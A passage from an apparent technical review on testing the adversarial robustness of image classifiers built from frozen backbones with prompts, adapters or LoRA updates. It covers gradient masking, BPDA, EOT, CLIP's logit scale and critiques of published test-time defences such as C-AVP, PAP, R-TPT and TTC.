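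The slope check also needs a suitable direction. *DRIFT* (2025) uses ten random directions of length 1 per image on a ViT-B/16, and reports mismatches between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻² as a sign of "informative, non-masked gradients". The median gradient had length 1.67. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the typical slope in a random direction is 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. If the mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes, and a gradient of all zeros would have produced similar mismatches. Measuring in the direction given by the signs of the computed gradient is a stricter check because the slope is much larger there.

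### Attacks that go around the module

BPDA takes three steps:

1. Run the deployed classifier forwards exactly as it is.
2. In the backward pass, replace the troublesome part with a differentiable function that gives similar outputs.
3. Use the resulting gradient in PGD, and count only images that fool the deployed classifier.

Athalye and colleagues found it important to make the replacement only in the backward pass. For some defences, making it in the forward pass too left the attack many times weaker or completely ineffective. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

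Suppose the deployed classifier is F(x) = f(m(x)), where f is the backbone and m a front end that returns almost the same image. The simplest replacement treats m as the identity, whose derivative is 1:

∇F(x) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = m(x)

Replacing the front end's derivative with the identity can work better than using the exact gradient, because two functions with nearly equal values can have very different derivatives. For example, a hypothetical front end could change each pixel x to x + 0.001·sin(5000x). This never moves a pixel by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. But its derivative is 1 + 5cos(5000x), which varies between −4 and 6 and has the wrong sign over about 44% of the range. The exact gradient is therefore a poor guide across a distance of 8/255, even though the front end is smooth everywhere. The identity leaves out the sine term's derivative,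 so the attack follows the backbone's gradient.

The approximation suits the real front end for similar reasons: it has a skip connection, is barely trained, and has almost no effect on clean accuracy, so m(x) stays close to x. Boytsov and colleagues simplified the attack further by evaluating the backbone's gradient at x instead of m(x). Each step is then the step PGD would take on the bare backbone, so their BPDA is nearly a transfer attack.

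They used an explicit transfer attack for a harder case, in which the frozen backbone had already been adversarially trained. They used APGD to generate adversarial images against the backbone, then passed those images to the classifier with its front end. The table gives results for 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The randomised ensemble picks one of three front-end models at random for each query. AutoAttack on the ensemble consisted of APGD with averaged gradients, followed by Square.

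| Backbone's training ε | Clean, single model | Three gradient attacks | Full AutoAttack | Transfer | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

For the single model in the first row, Square reveals gradient masking but doesn't show how far accuracy can fall under attack. Accuracy is 26 points higher under full AutoAttack, which includes Square, than under the transfer attack, and even the transfer result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

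For this model, Boytsov and colleagues report 41.0 ± 4.3% under AutoAttack and 15.2 ± 3.2% under the transfer attack. For the ensemble, they report 90.8 ± 2.5% and 18.2 ± 3.6%. They label these 99% intervals, but for 500 images the widths are close to those of 95% intervals. The 99% intervals would be about ±5.7 and ±4.1 points for the single model, and ±3.3 and ±4.4 for the ensemble. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the differences between the AutoAttack and transfer figures are much larger than the intervals.

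If adversarial images made against the backbone alone do more damage than an end-to-end attack, the end-to-end attack has failed. The cause could be a bug, such as a detached gradient or a network left in training mode, rather than gradient masking. If the images do less damage, the classifier could still be masking its gradients, because the module may have given it different weaknesses from the backbone's.

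### When the identity is a poor stand-in

The identity works for a front end because the input image and the output have the same form and nearly the same values. Other modules meet these conditions less well or not at all.

A pixel prompt computes x + v. Its derivative with respect to x is already the identity, so proper BPDA gives the same gradient as ordinary PGD. Evaluating the backbone at x instead would be worse because it leaves out v.

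Token prompts are learned constants that change how the other tokens interact. They don't transform the image, so there is no image-to-image function to replace. Leaving the prompts out gives the bare transformer's gradient, which failed badly on the prompt-tuned baselines.

Replacing an adapter, h ↦ h + A(h), with the identity in the backward pass keeps the skip connection and drops the gradient of A, as the detaching error does. This approximation is reasonable if A changes its input only slightly, but an adapter trained for robustness may matter because it changes the features a lot. Ignoring a LoRA update in the backward pass likewise brings back some of the backbone's gradient, but once the update is merged into the weights, there is no separate module to replace.

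In these cases an evaluator can still run BPDA as an additional attack. Any images it breaks that end-to-end PGD misses count as successful attacks. If it breaks none, the reason may be a poor approximation. A better replacement for a suspect adapter would be a smoother network trained to reproduce the adapter's outputs and used only in the backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues stress that such choices depend on the defence and that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack.

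### Randomised classifiers and EOT

A random classifier needs another correction. Let r stand for the random choices made in one query. EOT estimates the gradient of the average loss by drawing r several times at the same image:

∇ 𝔼ᵣ[ L(Fᵣ(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(F_rᵢ(x), y)

PGD then uses the sign of this average gradient for one step and takes new draws for the next. If an ensemble picks at random among three known models, an attacker can compute the exact average over all three instead of sampling. The finished images still need testing on fresh draws.

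Boytsov and colleagues separated the effect of randomness from that of masking by building ensembles without front ends that chose randomly among a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a ViT. When the three models were trained at ε = 2/255, their individual accuracies under PGD averaged 30 ± 2%, but the ensemble's accuracy under PGD without averaging was 64 ± 6%. Randomness was the obstacle for PGD, and AutoAttack overcame it, reducing the ensemble's accuracy to 29 ± 5%.

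AutoAttack failed against the ensemble of front-end models, leaving 90.8% accuracy. Averaging three misleading gradients doesn't give a useful gradient. Random switching also interferes with Square, because the scores it compares can come from different models. On CIFAR-10, Square left 78 ± 5% accuracy on an ensemble of three plain ViTs, whereas simple PGD left only 1 ± 1%. An attack on a randomised defence with suspect gradients therefore needs both corrections, computing the BPDA gradient for each draw and then averaging the results.

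Averaging can also help with a deterministic classifier whose loss is jagged. Pintor and colleagues attacked the discontinuous k-winners-take-all network by averaging over 2,000 random points near the image. This, together with more steps and a corrected PGD implementation, lowered accuracy from 67% to 9% on 100 images.

### Saturated attention in vision transformers

Masking can also come from arithmetic inside an otherwise normal backbone. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain and Dutta (2024) attribute weak attacks on vision transformers to the softmax in every attention block. The softmax turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. If the highest score exceeds the next by Δ, the second-highest score's weight is e^−Δ times the highest score's weight. With Δ = 40, that ratio is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The highest score's weight is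 then practically 1, and small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, so almost no gradient flows through the scores. Some gradient still flows through the values being averaged and through the skip connections, which may be why attacks get weaker but don't fail completely.

Jain and Dutta's plots for a normally trained ViT-B/16 extend to gaps of about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. Their remedy, adaptive attention scaling (AAS), multiplies the scores in each block by a factor of at most 1. It chooses the factors by maximising a measure of distance between the features of the original and rescaled networks, then attacks the rescaled network. GAMA, the second attack in the table, avoids the softmax at the network's output. All results are for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 at ε = 8/255.

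| Dataset | Clean | PGD-100 | PGD-100 with AAS | GAMA | GAMA with AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.43% | 61.10% | 58.01% | 59.78% | 57.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.47% | 30.01% | 27.02% | 28.97% | 26.08% |
| ImageNet-100 | 68.03% | 29.75% | 26.12% | 28.07% | 25.64% |

GAMA also improves with AAS, which suggests that the output softmax isn't the only problem. The number of steps isn't the only problem either, since Jain and Dutta found that PGD didn't close the gap even after 1,000 steps.

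They attribute the effect to floating-point underflow, in which a number becomes too small for the computer to represent. In single precision, e^−Δ becomes zero only when Δ exceeds about 103. The gradient is negligible at much smaller values of Δ, even in exact arithmetic, so ordinary saturation may explain much of the effect. Rescaling would help in either case.

A more serious doubt is whether they measured accuracy under attack on the original network or the rescaled one. Rescaling changes the network's function, as they acknowledge, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers clean accuracy from 87.43% to 87.31%. If they used the rescaled network, the lower accuracies they report aren't upper bounds on the original network's accuracy under attack. An evaluator who uses AAS should make the adversarial images on the rescaled network and count only those that fool the original.

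AutoAttack was still stronger in their tests. On six adversarially trained transformers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 4.5 to 6.1 points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, but adding AAS to PGD-100 reduced the difference to at most 1.5 points. A model made by adding a module to a frozen transformer inherits the transformer's attention scores, and a LoRA update to the matrices that produce those scores can make the gaps larger. PGD alone is therefore likely to overstate the robust accuracy of such models by several points.

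### CLIP's logit scale and half precision

CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before the final softmax. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 0.2. The logits then differ by 20, and the wrong class has probability

1 / (1 + e²⁰) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the wrong logit equals this probability, and the derivative with respect to the correct logit is its negative. The smallest positive number in half precision is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. Both derivatives therefore become zero, so every pixel's gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. With two classes, this happens whenever the cosine gap exceeds about 0.17.

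Single precision can represent 2 × 10⁻⁹, but computing only the loss in single precision may not be enough. If the image feature vector has 512 entries, a typical entry of a class vector is about 0.04, so the gradient for one feature is about 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.04, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. This gradient also rounds to zero if the image encoder runs in half precision.

The safest remedy is to run the whole attack in single precision. The attacker can also use the difference between logits as the loss, or divide the logits by 100 for the attack only. In this example, dividing by 100 raises the wrong class's probability to 0.45. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a scaling factor meant to minimise such rounding errors. With many classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so it is best to run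 the attack with and without rescaling and count the successes from both runs.

All this is arithmetic and doesn't show that any published CLIP evaluation failed this way. Jain and Dutta didn't test CLIP. In the NAP-Tuning paper, plain CLIP's accuracy dropped to 0.0% when AutoAttack replaced PGD-100, which fits this explanation but also fits a badly chosen step size. The problem has occurred with another defence, defensive distillation, which produces logits so extreme that the softmax gradient becomes unusable. When Pintor and colleagues made PGD use the logits directly, the distilled model's accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. One way to check a CLIP evaluation is to count the correctly classified images whose gradient is zero at every pixel, which takes one backward pass per image.

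### Planting an adversarial image

The tests so far look for signs of a failing attack, and an attack can fail without showing any of them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose checking the attack on a problem where an adversarial image certainly exists. Applied to a frozen backbone with an added module, the procedure is:

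1. Keep the backbone and the module, but remove the classification head.
2. Around one test image, draw random images well within ε and at least one at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Train a new two-class linear head to separate the features of the inner images from those of the outer ones. Skip the test image if the head can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the test image. Every outer image is a known adversarial image, so a good attack should succeed.
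5. Try about as many random images as the attack makes queries, to see whether the task is too easy.

For CLIP, two learned class vectors can replace the text features. Zimmermann and colleagues made a similar change for a classifier that compares features with fixed class prototypes.

Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on 95% of images, and the original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed. One attack found the planted images only 4% of the time. Its code hadn't frozen the statistics in the batch-normalisation layers, so the network changed during the attack. The same error can occur with a supposedly frozen backbone, because those statistics can change even when the weights don't. After Zimmermann's team froze the statistics and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the attack found every planted image. It also reduced the defence's robust accuracy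 from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the new classifier was too easy to fool, and random images succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistake on images that were misclassified from the start. The planted problem couldn't reveal this because the new classifier labels every starting image correctly.

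## Attacking prompts that are chosen or tuned at test time

An ordinary prompt has the same value for every image, so the attacker can load it once and take gradients through it. Some defences choose a prompt from a stored set, or tune one, only after the image arrives. Write p(x) for the prompt that the defence produces for image x. The deployed classifier is then F(x) = f(x, p(x)), and its gradient has two parts:

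∇F(x) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂p)·(dp/dx)

The second part describes how a change to the image changes the prompt. If the defence chooses a prompt from a set, p(x) is constant until the choice switches, and then it jumps. The derivative dp/dx is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no information about a nearby switch. If the defence tunes the prompt by gradient descent, the attacker has to differentiate through every tuning step.

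Such a defence adapts its prompt to the image after the attacker has chosen that image. An attacker who knows the rule for adapting the prompt can still work out which prompt each candidate image will produce and choose the image accordingly.

### Nine earlier test-time defences

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that alter the image or the network for each test image. None of the nine uses prompts, but the attacks also apply to prompts chosen or tuned at test time. The table shows six of the defences, tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The original closed-loop control model wasn't public, so they trained their own, which scored 34.5% on the kind of test the defence's inventors had used. The last column shows the same network's accuracy under attack without the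 test-time step.

| Defence | Attack | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based purification | Exact gradients through all ten purification steps, averaged over 200 random draws | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Closed-loop control | BPDA, treating the test-time corrections as constants | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | BPDA, averaging gradients over the intermediate images | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
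| Hedge Defense | BPDA on a 5-step version of a 20-step defence, and transfer from the network alone | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Neural ODE layer | Transfer from the network alone | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Anti-adversary | RayS, which uses only predicted labels | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Four of the nine defences, including Hedge Defense and the neural ODE layer, made an already robust network less robust. All nine took between 2 and 518 times as long as the network alone to classify an image.

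No single attack worked best in every case. Exact gradients through the unrolled steps are the obvious choice when the steps are few and differentiable. Over many steps these gradients can vanish or explode, so the attacker can instead recompute the test-time correction at every attack step and treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. This worked against closed-loop control, a defence that adds corrections to the network's activations, although its inventors had argued that the gradient was too difficult to calculate. The evaluator can also save computation by attacking a shortened version of the defence, as long as the finished images are tested on the full version.

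Transferring adversarial images from the static network takes little compute and is sometimes the strongest attack, but AutoAttack's default output is unsuitable for it. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the network already misclassified that image. If the network is fairly robust, most of the images it returns are therefore clean. For the neural ODE layer, transferring AutoAttack's output left 60.9% accuracy, while transferring every image that APGD had pushed towards a higher loss left 52.2%. Croce and colleagues recommend transferring the unsuccessful attempts too, because an image that narrowly fails to fool the static network may fool the adapted one.

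If the defence is deterministic, the evaluator can count an image as misclassified when any of these attacks succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does. If the defence is random, the evaluator should choose one attacked version of each test image, then measure accuracy on those versions with new random draws of the defence.

### One pixel prompt per class

The class-wise prompts of Chen and colleagues, a method they call C-AVP, involve a choice but no optimisation at test time. The classifier adds each class's pattern vᵢ to the image in turn, runs the network, and records only the score of the class that the pattern belongs to. The prediction is the class with the largest of these composite scores:

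sᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x + vᵢ),  prediction = argmaxᵢ sᵢ(x)

An attack succeeds when a wrong class's composite score exceeds the correct one's, so the natural loss is

max over k ≠ y of s_k(x + δ) − s_y(x + δ)

An attack that uses only the correct class's prompt has a different goal from changing the deployed rule's prediction. Suppose it changes a cat image so that, with the cat prompt added, the network gives 0.40 to "cat" and 0.60 to "dog". The attack code records a success. But the deployed rule compares the 0.40 with the "dog" score when the dog prompt is added, not with the 0.60. If that score is 0.30, the prediction is still "cat".

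AutoAttack can run directly on the composite scores, which form an ordinary list with one number per class, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate the choice of prompt. With ten classes, this takes about ten times the usual compute. If the scores are probabilities, the attacker should use their logarithms, which keep the same ranking and are less prone to vanishing gradients. Raw logits would be wrong here because adding 5 to every logit in one of the ten runs leaves that run's probabilities unchanged but could change which class has the largest logit across runs.

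Chen and colleagues tested C-AVP on CIFAR-10 with a normally trained ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255:

| Prompt | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for all images | 27.75% | 16.9% | 16.81% | 16.81% | 16.7% |
| One per class, trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% | 13.63% | 13.6% | 13.58% |
| One per class, trained jointly (C-AVP) | 57.57% | 34.75% | 34.62% | 34.51% | 33.63% |

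A single pattern shared by all classes has too little capacity. Training a separate pattern for each class worked even worse, because each pattern learned to push any image towards its own class, so the largest composite score was a poor guide to the image's true class. C-AVP adds three penalties for mismatches between patterns and images. Most of the improvement came from the one that stops a pattern from pulling images of other classes towards its own.

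However, as the loss is written, no part of training attacks the rule that makes the prediction. The adversarial term attacks each image through the correct class's prompt, and the penalty that compares composite scores uses clean images.

It's also unclear from the paper whether the test attacked the bare network, a single prompt or the composite scores, and the nearly level results from 10 to 100 steps don't show which. Chen and colleagues published their code, so an evaluator can check which function PGD receives. If it isn't the composite scores, repeating the test on them with PGD-100 and 1,000 images would take about a million forward passes through a small network, or minutes on a modern GPU.

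The paper's comparison with other defences needs the same check. It lists closed-loop control at 50.6% under PGD-10, apparently at 8/255. According to Croce and colleagues, its developers reported 11% at 8/255 and about 50% at 2/255.

### Phase and amplitude prompts

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose PAP in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-Aware Prompting*. PAP uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). They train one phase prompt and one amplitude prompt for each class. At test time, the network first classifies the image without prompts. PAP then adds the predicted class's prompts and the network classifies the result, so the network runs twice rather than once per class.

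On CIFAR-10 with a normally trained ResNet-18, PAP raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0.00% to 37.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.83% to 87.12%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under attack from 0.00% to only 5.33%.

Xu and colleagues almost certainly ran AutoAttack on the network without the prompts. Only a later test includes attackers who know the prompts, and one of the control experiments also suggests this. When they blurred the images before classification, the ResNet-18 without prompts scored 25.92% under AutoAttack. A Gaussian blur is a fixed, differentiable filter, so an attack through it should reduce a normally trained network's score to about zero.

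If every attacked image had already fooled the bare network, the first prediction was always wrong, and PAP reached 37.34% while always adding a wrong class's prompts. Xu and colleagues had prepared for this with a loss term that trains the network to find the correct class even when the prompts don't match. Without that term, both clean accuracy and average accuracy under attack fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The choice of prompt also mattered less than one would expect from the design, since a single pair of prompts shared by all classes scored 31.81%.

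For the later test, the attacker maximises the classification loss after adding the correct class's prompts. Xu and colleagues retrained PAP and C-AVP against this attack and then evaluated both:

| Network and prompts | Clean | 20 attack steps | 40 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained, C-AVP | 77.74% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Normally trained, PAP | 90.44% | 27.95% | 17.64% |
| Adversarially trained, C-AVP | 83.08% | 45.32% | 45.08% |
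| Adversarially trained, PAP | 84.70% | 47.94% | 47.04% |

On the normally trained network, doubling the number of steps lowered PAP's accuracy by another ten points. The attack hadn't converged, so 17.64% is a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack, and several hundred steps with restarts might lower it much further.

The attack also skips the first classification. It always uses the correct class's prompts, although the image it produces may lead PAP to add others. A complete attack treats each possible choice j separately and looks for an image that makes PAP choose j and then misclassify the result. Let z(x′) be the bare network's logits and z(x′; j) its logits after PAP has added the prompts of class j. The attacker maximises the smaller of two margins:

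min( z_j(x′) − max over i ≠ j of zᵢ(x′),  max over i ≠ y of zᵢ(x′; j) − z_y(x′; j) )

If both margins are positive, PAP selects j and its final answer is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten runs. One of them leaves the first prediction correct and attacks only the second.

PAP's gains on adversarially trained networks are doubtful for another reason. On the ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, PAP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.94% to 52.31%. By default, AutoAttack returns an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails, which happened on 15.78% and 44.94% of images for the bare network. If Xu and colleagues transferred this default output, about 61% of the test images were unperturbed. When the attacker knew the prompts and used plain PGD, PAP kept 47.04% accuracy, about two points above the bare network's score under AutoAttack.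 Plain PGD is usually weaker than AutoAttack by about that much, so the result doesn't show that PAP adds any robustness.

### What the re-tests settle about C-AVP

Xu and colleagues tested C-AVP in three ways on the normally trained ResNet-18, with very different results:

| Test | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, main comparison | 92.67% | 0.61% |
| AutoAttack, C-AVP's own choice rule | 52.17% | 32.26% |
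| Attack with known prompts, after retraining | 77.74% | 0.01% |

The main comparison apparently chose C-AVP's prompts by predicted label, as PAP does. An image that had fooled the network without a prompt then received the prompt for the wrong class, which pushed it further towards that class. The 0.61% was therefore measured with C-AVP's prompts but PAP's selection rule.

The 32.26% obtained with C-AVP's own rule is close to the 33.63% that Chen and colleagues reported under PGD-100. We would expect this agreement if AutoAttack ran on the bare network here too and the original PGD images also came from the bare network. It could equally be a coincidence.

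The 0.01% isn't decisive, because Xu and colleagues had retrained the prompts, the attack used only the correct class's prompt, and clean accuracy was far from what C-AVP's own rule gives. None of the three tests, as described, maximises the difference between composite scores. They neither confirm nor refute C-AVP's 34%, though a network with 0% robust accuracy and ten added patterns is unlikely to keep it.

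### R-TPT and the contribution of random views

Test-time prompt tuning for CLIP usually changes the text prompt for each image. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, adapted it as a defence. R-TPT works in four steps:

1. Make a batch of 64 views of the image by random augmentation.
2. Select the views on which CLIP is most confident.
3. Take one optimisation step on a text prompt of four learned vectors, to make those predictions more confident still.
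4. Average the predictions over all views, with less weight on views whose features have no close neighbours.

Sheng and colleagues computed the adversarial images on CLIP before adaptation, arguing that real attackers have the public model but don't know the victim's algorithm. They varied the attack method and the attacker's text template, but their main experiments didn't include attacks computed through the views or the tuning.

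With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, PGD-7 and a budget given as "1.0" (presumably 1/255), average results over eight datasets were:

| Version | Clean | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain average over views | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| Weighted average over views | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| All of R-TPT | 53.7% | 45.8% |

Almost all the robustness comes from averaging over random views. Prompt tuning adds 1.2 points on its own and 1.5 points on top of the weighted average. Augmentation helps against transferred images because it disturbs a perturbation that the attacker fitted to one exact image. In principle, it does not stop an attacker who averages gradients over random views.

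The average includes faulty results for one dataset, Aircraft. Each method's accuracy there is exactly the same on clean and attacked images (15.7% for undefended CLIP and 17.5% for R-TPT), so the attack evidently changed nothing. Without Aircraft, undefended CLIP averages 0.5% and R-TPT 49.9%. The error doesn't favour R-TPT, but it shows that nobody checked whether the attack worked on the undefended model.

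The tuning step looks like the hard part for an attacker and is probably the easiest. Sheng and colleagues use a single step of Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step the scaling cancels the gradient's size and leaves only its sign. Ignoring weight decay, the tuned prompt is

p(x) ≈ p₀ − 0.005·sign(g(x))

where p₀ is the starting prompt, 0.005 the learning rate and g(x) the gradient of the tuning loss. The sign doesn't change until an entry of g crosses zero, so dp/dx is practically zero. An attacker who recomputes the prompt at each attack step and treats it as a constant loses almost nothing compared with one who differentiates through the tuning.

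The attack on R-TPT is therefore PGD through the random views, with the gradient averaged over draws. Where an augmentation isn't differentiable, BPDA can replace it with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. The attacker can also save time by using fewer views. On one dataset, R-TPT's accuracy under the original attack was 40.0% with 16 views and 41.0% with 64, so the 16-view version should be a good surrogate.

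*TAPT* (2024) also tunes a prompt for each test image, to realign an attacked image's features with the text features of the correct class. A claim that it is robust needs the same test, with the prompt recomputed while the attack runs. If the tuning takes several steps, the approximation for a single Adam step no longer holds, so the evaluator should also try exact gradients through the unrolled steps.

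### Counterattacks and their off switch

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) changes the image rather than the prompt. Its test-time counterattack (TTC) adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 that moves the image's features as far as possible from their original position. This is meant to push an attacked image out of a misleading region of feature space. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, objects that leaving this region doesn't necessarily move the image towards the correct class.

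To protect clean images, TTC first adds random noise n and measures how far the features move:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Xing and colleagues found that attacked images are unusually stable under small noise. Their defense, test-time counterattack (TTC), therefore adds small random noise to each image and measures τ, the relative change in the image's embedding. If τ is below 0.2, TTC counterattacks. Otherwise it returns the image with only the noise added.

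Test-time counterattack (TTC) was evaluated against an attacker who has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know about the counterattack. Over 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17%, while average clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At ε = 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, TTC reached 20.63%, compared with 0.09% for plain CLIP.

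The same comparison includes versions of CLIP with adversarially fine-tuned image encoders. The best of them scored 28.76% at 1/255, about ten points below TTC. This doesn't show that TTC is more robust, because the attack on TTC left out its test-time defence, whereas the fine-tuned encoders have no test-time step and the attacker knew everything about them.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat test-time defences, and they describe one. The attack approximates the counterattack by a single gradient step and maximises the classification loss of the counterattacked image. This requires the derivative of a gradient, which takes more computation than ordinary PGD but is feasible. They say the attack may break the defence, but they report no results for it.

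The threshold is simpler to attack. An attacker can look for an image that CLIP misclassifies under random noise and whose τ is at least the threshold of 0.2, so that TTC skips its counterattack. Random noise of the same size gives hardly any protection by itself, with only 3.86% accuracy under the original attack. The attacker's loss needs two terms, both averaged over random noise: the classification loss, and a penalty when τ is below the threshold. The attack would have to be run to find out how many images within 1/255 meet both conditions. But on CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy equals that of random noise alone, 81.18%, which suggests that nearly all clean images there, where the search starts, already have τ above the threshold.

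Xing and colleagues name Hedge Defense as the method most like their own, TTC, because both run an attack on the incoming image. Croce and colleagues found that Hedge Defense gave no clear gain on any of three robust networks. TTC uses a different loss and a network without adversarial training. The second difference is hardly reassuring, because in the 2022 tests, accuracy with purification on such a network could fall to 3.7%.

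### New defences measured against untested ones

Newer work mostly extends these methods. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on TTC and uses several views of the image to guide the counterattack. *SS-TPT* (2026) keeps R-TPT's combination of views and prompt tuning but scores the quality of each view and uses the scores in both tuning and prediction. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to make its views. It reports 45.7% accuracy under attack with CLIP ViT-B/16 and a 5.0-point lead over R-TPT with ViT-B/32.

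A lead of that kind is informative only if the attack took both methods' test-time steps into account. If the adversarial images were made on plain CLIP, the ranking mostly measures how well each method disrupts perturbations that weren't designed for it, and the order could change under an adaptive attack. This may have happened with Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting, which was far ahead of FAP until the attack averaged over its random variations. A paper that uses R-TPT or TTC as a baseline should therefore attack both the baseline and its own method adaptively.

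## Measuring what adapters and low-rank updates add

A LoRA update stays fixed after training, unlike a prompt tuned at test time for each image, and the owner can merge it into the weights as W₀ + (α/r)·BA. Attack code for the backbone runs unchanged on the merged network, and any gradient attack is end-to-end because there is no separate branch to omit or detach. It is harder to tell how much of the measured robustness comes from the update, because the backbone and the classification head may also contribute.

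### Checking the merger

The check needs a few hundred images and four steps:

1. Put the merged and unmerged networks in evaluation mode and single precision.
2. Run the same images through both. The logits should agree up to rounding error.
3. Run the images through the backbone with the update removed and the same head. These logits should be clearly different.
4. Compare the merged network's logits with those of the deployed system.

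The second step catches scaling errors. Suppose a backbone weight is 0.50, the matching entry of BA is 0.03 and α/r is 2. The merged weight should be 0.56. Code that omits the factor gives 0.53, and code that merges twice gives 0.62.

The third step is necessary because B starts at zero. If the software creates the LoRA matrices but fails to load their trained values, the merged and unmerged networks agree perfectly because both are identical to the backbone.

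The fourth step catches errors that both rebuilt networks share, as well as differences in precision. Half-precision numbers near 0.04 are about 0.00003 apart, so merging in half precision erases a change of 0.00001 to such a weight. If the owner deploys the rounded network, the attacks should target that network.

Some modules can't be merged. An adapter has a non-linear function between its two matrices, so it has to remain a branch, and the evaluator still needs the gradient check for detached tensors. The same is true of LNLoRA, which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, built by putting a layer normalisation in front of the low-rank matrices:

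h = W₀z + BA·LN(z)

Layer normalisation rescales each token's features by their own spread, so doubling z doubles W₀z but leaves LN(z) practically unchanged. No single fixed matrix can reproduce this behaviour, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They folded the module's parameters into the network to plot how far the weights had moved, but an attack on that folded network would test a different function. The unfolded module is differentiable, so PGD and AutoAttack can run through it directly.

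### Traps that remain after merging

LoRA is often trained with dropout on the input to its branch, which makes the unmerged network's outputs random in training mode. Merging the branch into the backbone removes this dropout but not dropout elsewhere in the backbone, so evaluation mode is still necessary.

In convolutional backbones, the running averages in batch normalisation may change during adaptation, and a file that contains only A and B doesn't record the change. If they do change, the merged and unmerged networks will agree with each other but not with the deployed system. Some methods keep two sets of averages. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) describes one called TWINS, which trains the same weights with both the frozen averages from pretraining and newly updated ones. The attack has to use the same set as the deployed classifier.

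During AutoLoRa's training, attacked images pass through the main network, and clean images pass through the main network plus a LoRA branch. The predictions on clean images serve as targets for the main network. Xu and colleagues drop the branch at inference, so an evaluator who merged the LoRA matrices into the main network would be attacking the wrong network. AutoLoRa also trains all the weights of the main network, so its results aren't evidence about small modules on frozen backbones.

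### Controls that locate the robustness

A correct attack gives the robust accuracy of the whole classifier. To find how much of that accuracy comes from the module, the evaluator has to train other classifiers for comparison and attack each one with new adversarial images made for it.

| Control | How to build it | What the difference from the finished classifier measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare backbone | Keep the backbone and its existing head | Everything that adaptation added |
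| Head alone | Freeze the backbone and train only a linear head, with the same attacked images as training data | The module |
| Module trained on clean images | Train the same module and head without attacks | Adversarial training, as opposed to the module's structure or extra training on the task |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | Start from the same weights and train all of them with the same data and attack | The cost of freezing the backbone |

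If the backbone has no head for the new classes, the first control needs one trained on clean images. Removing the module from the finished classifier cannot replace the second control, because the classifier's head was trained with the module and may do badly without it.

The controls matter most when the backbone was adversarially pretrained. Suppose a head alone reaches 30% robust accuracy, a LoRA update with a head reaches 32%, and full adversarial fine-tuning reaches 40%. A paper could truthfully report that LoRA keeps 80% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning. But the update's share of the available gain is only

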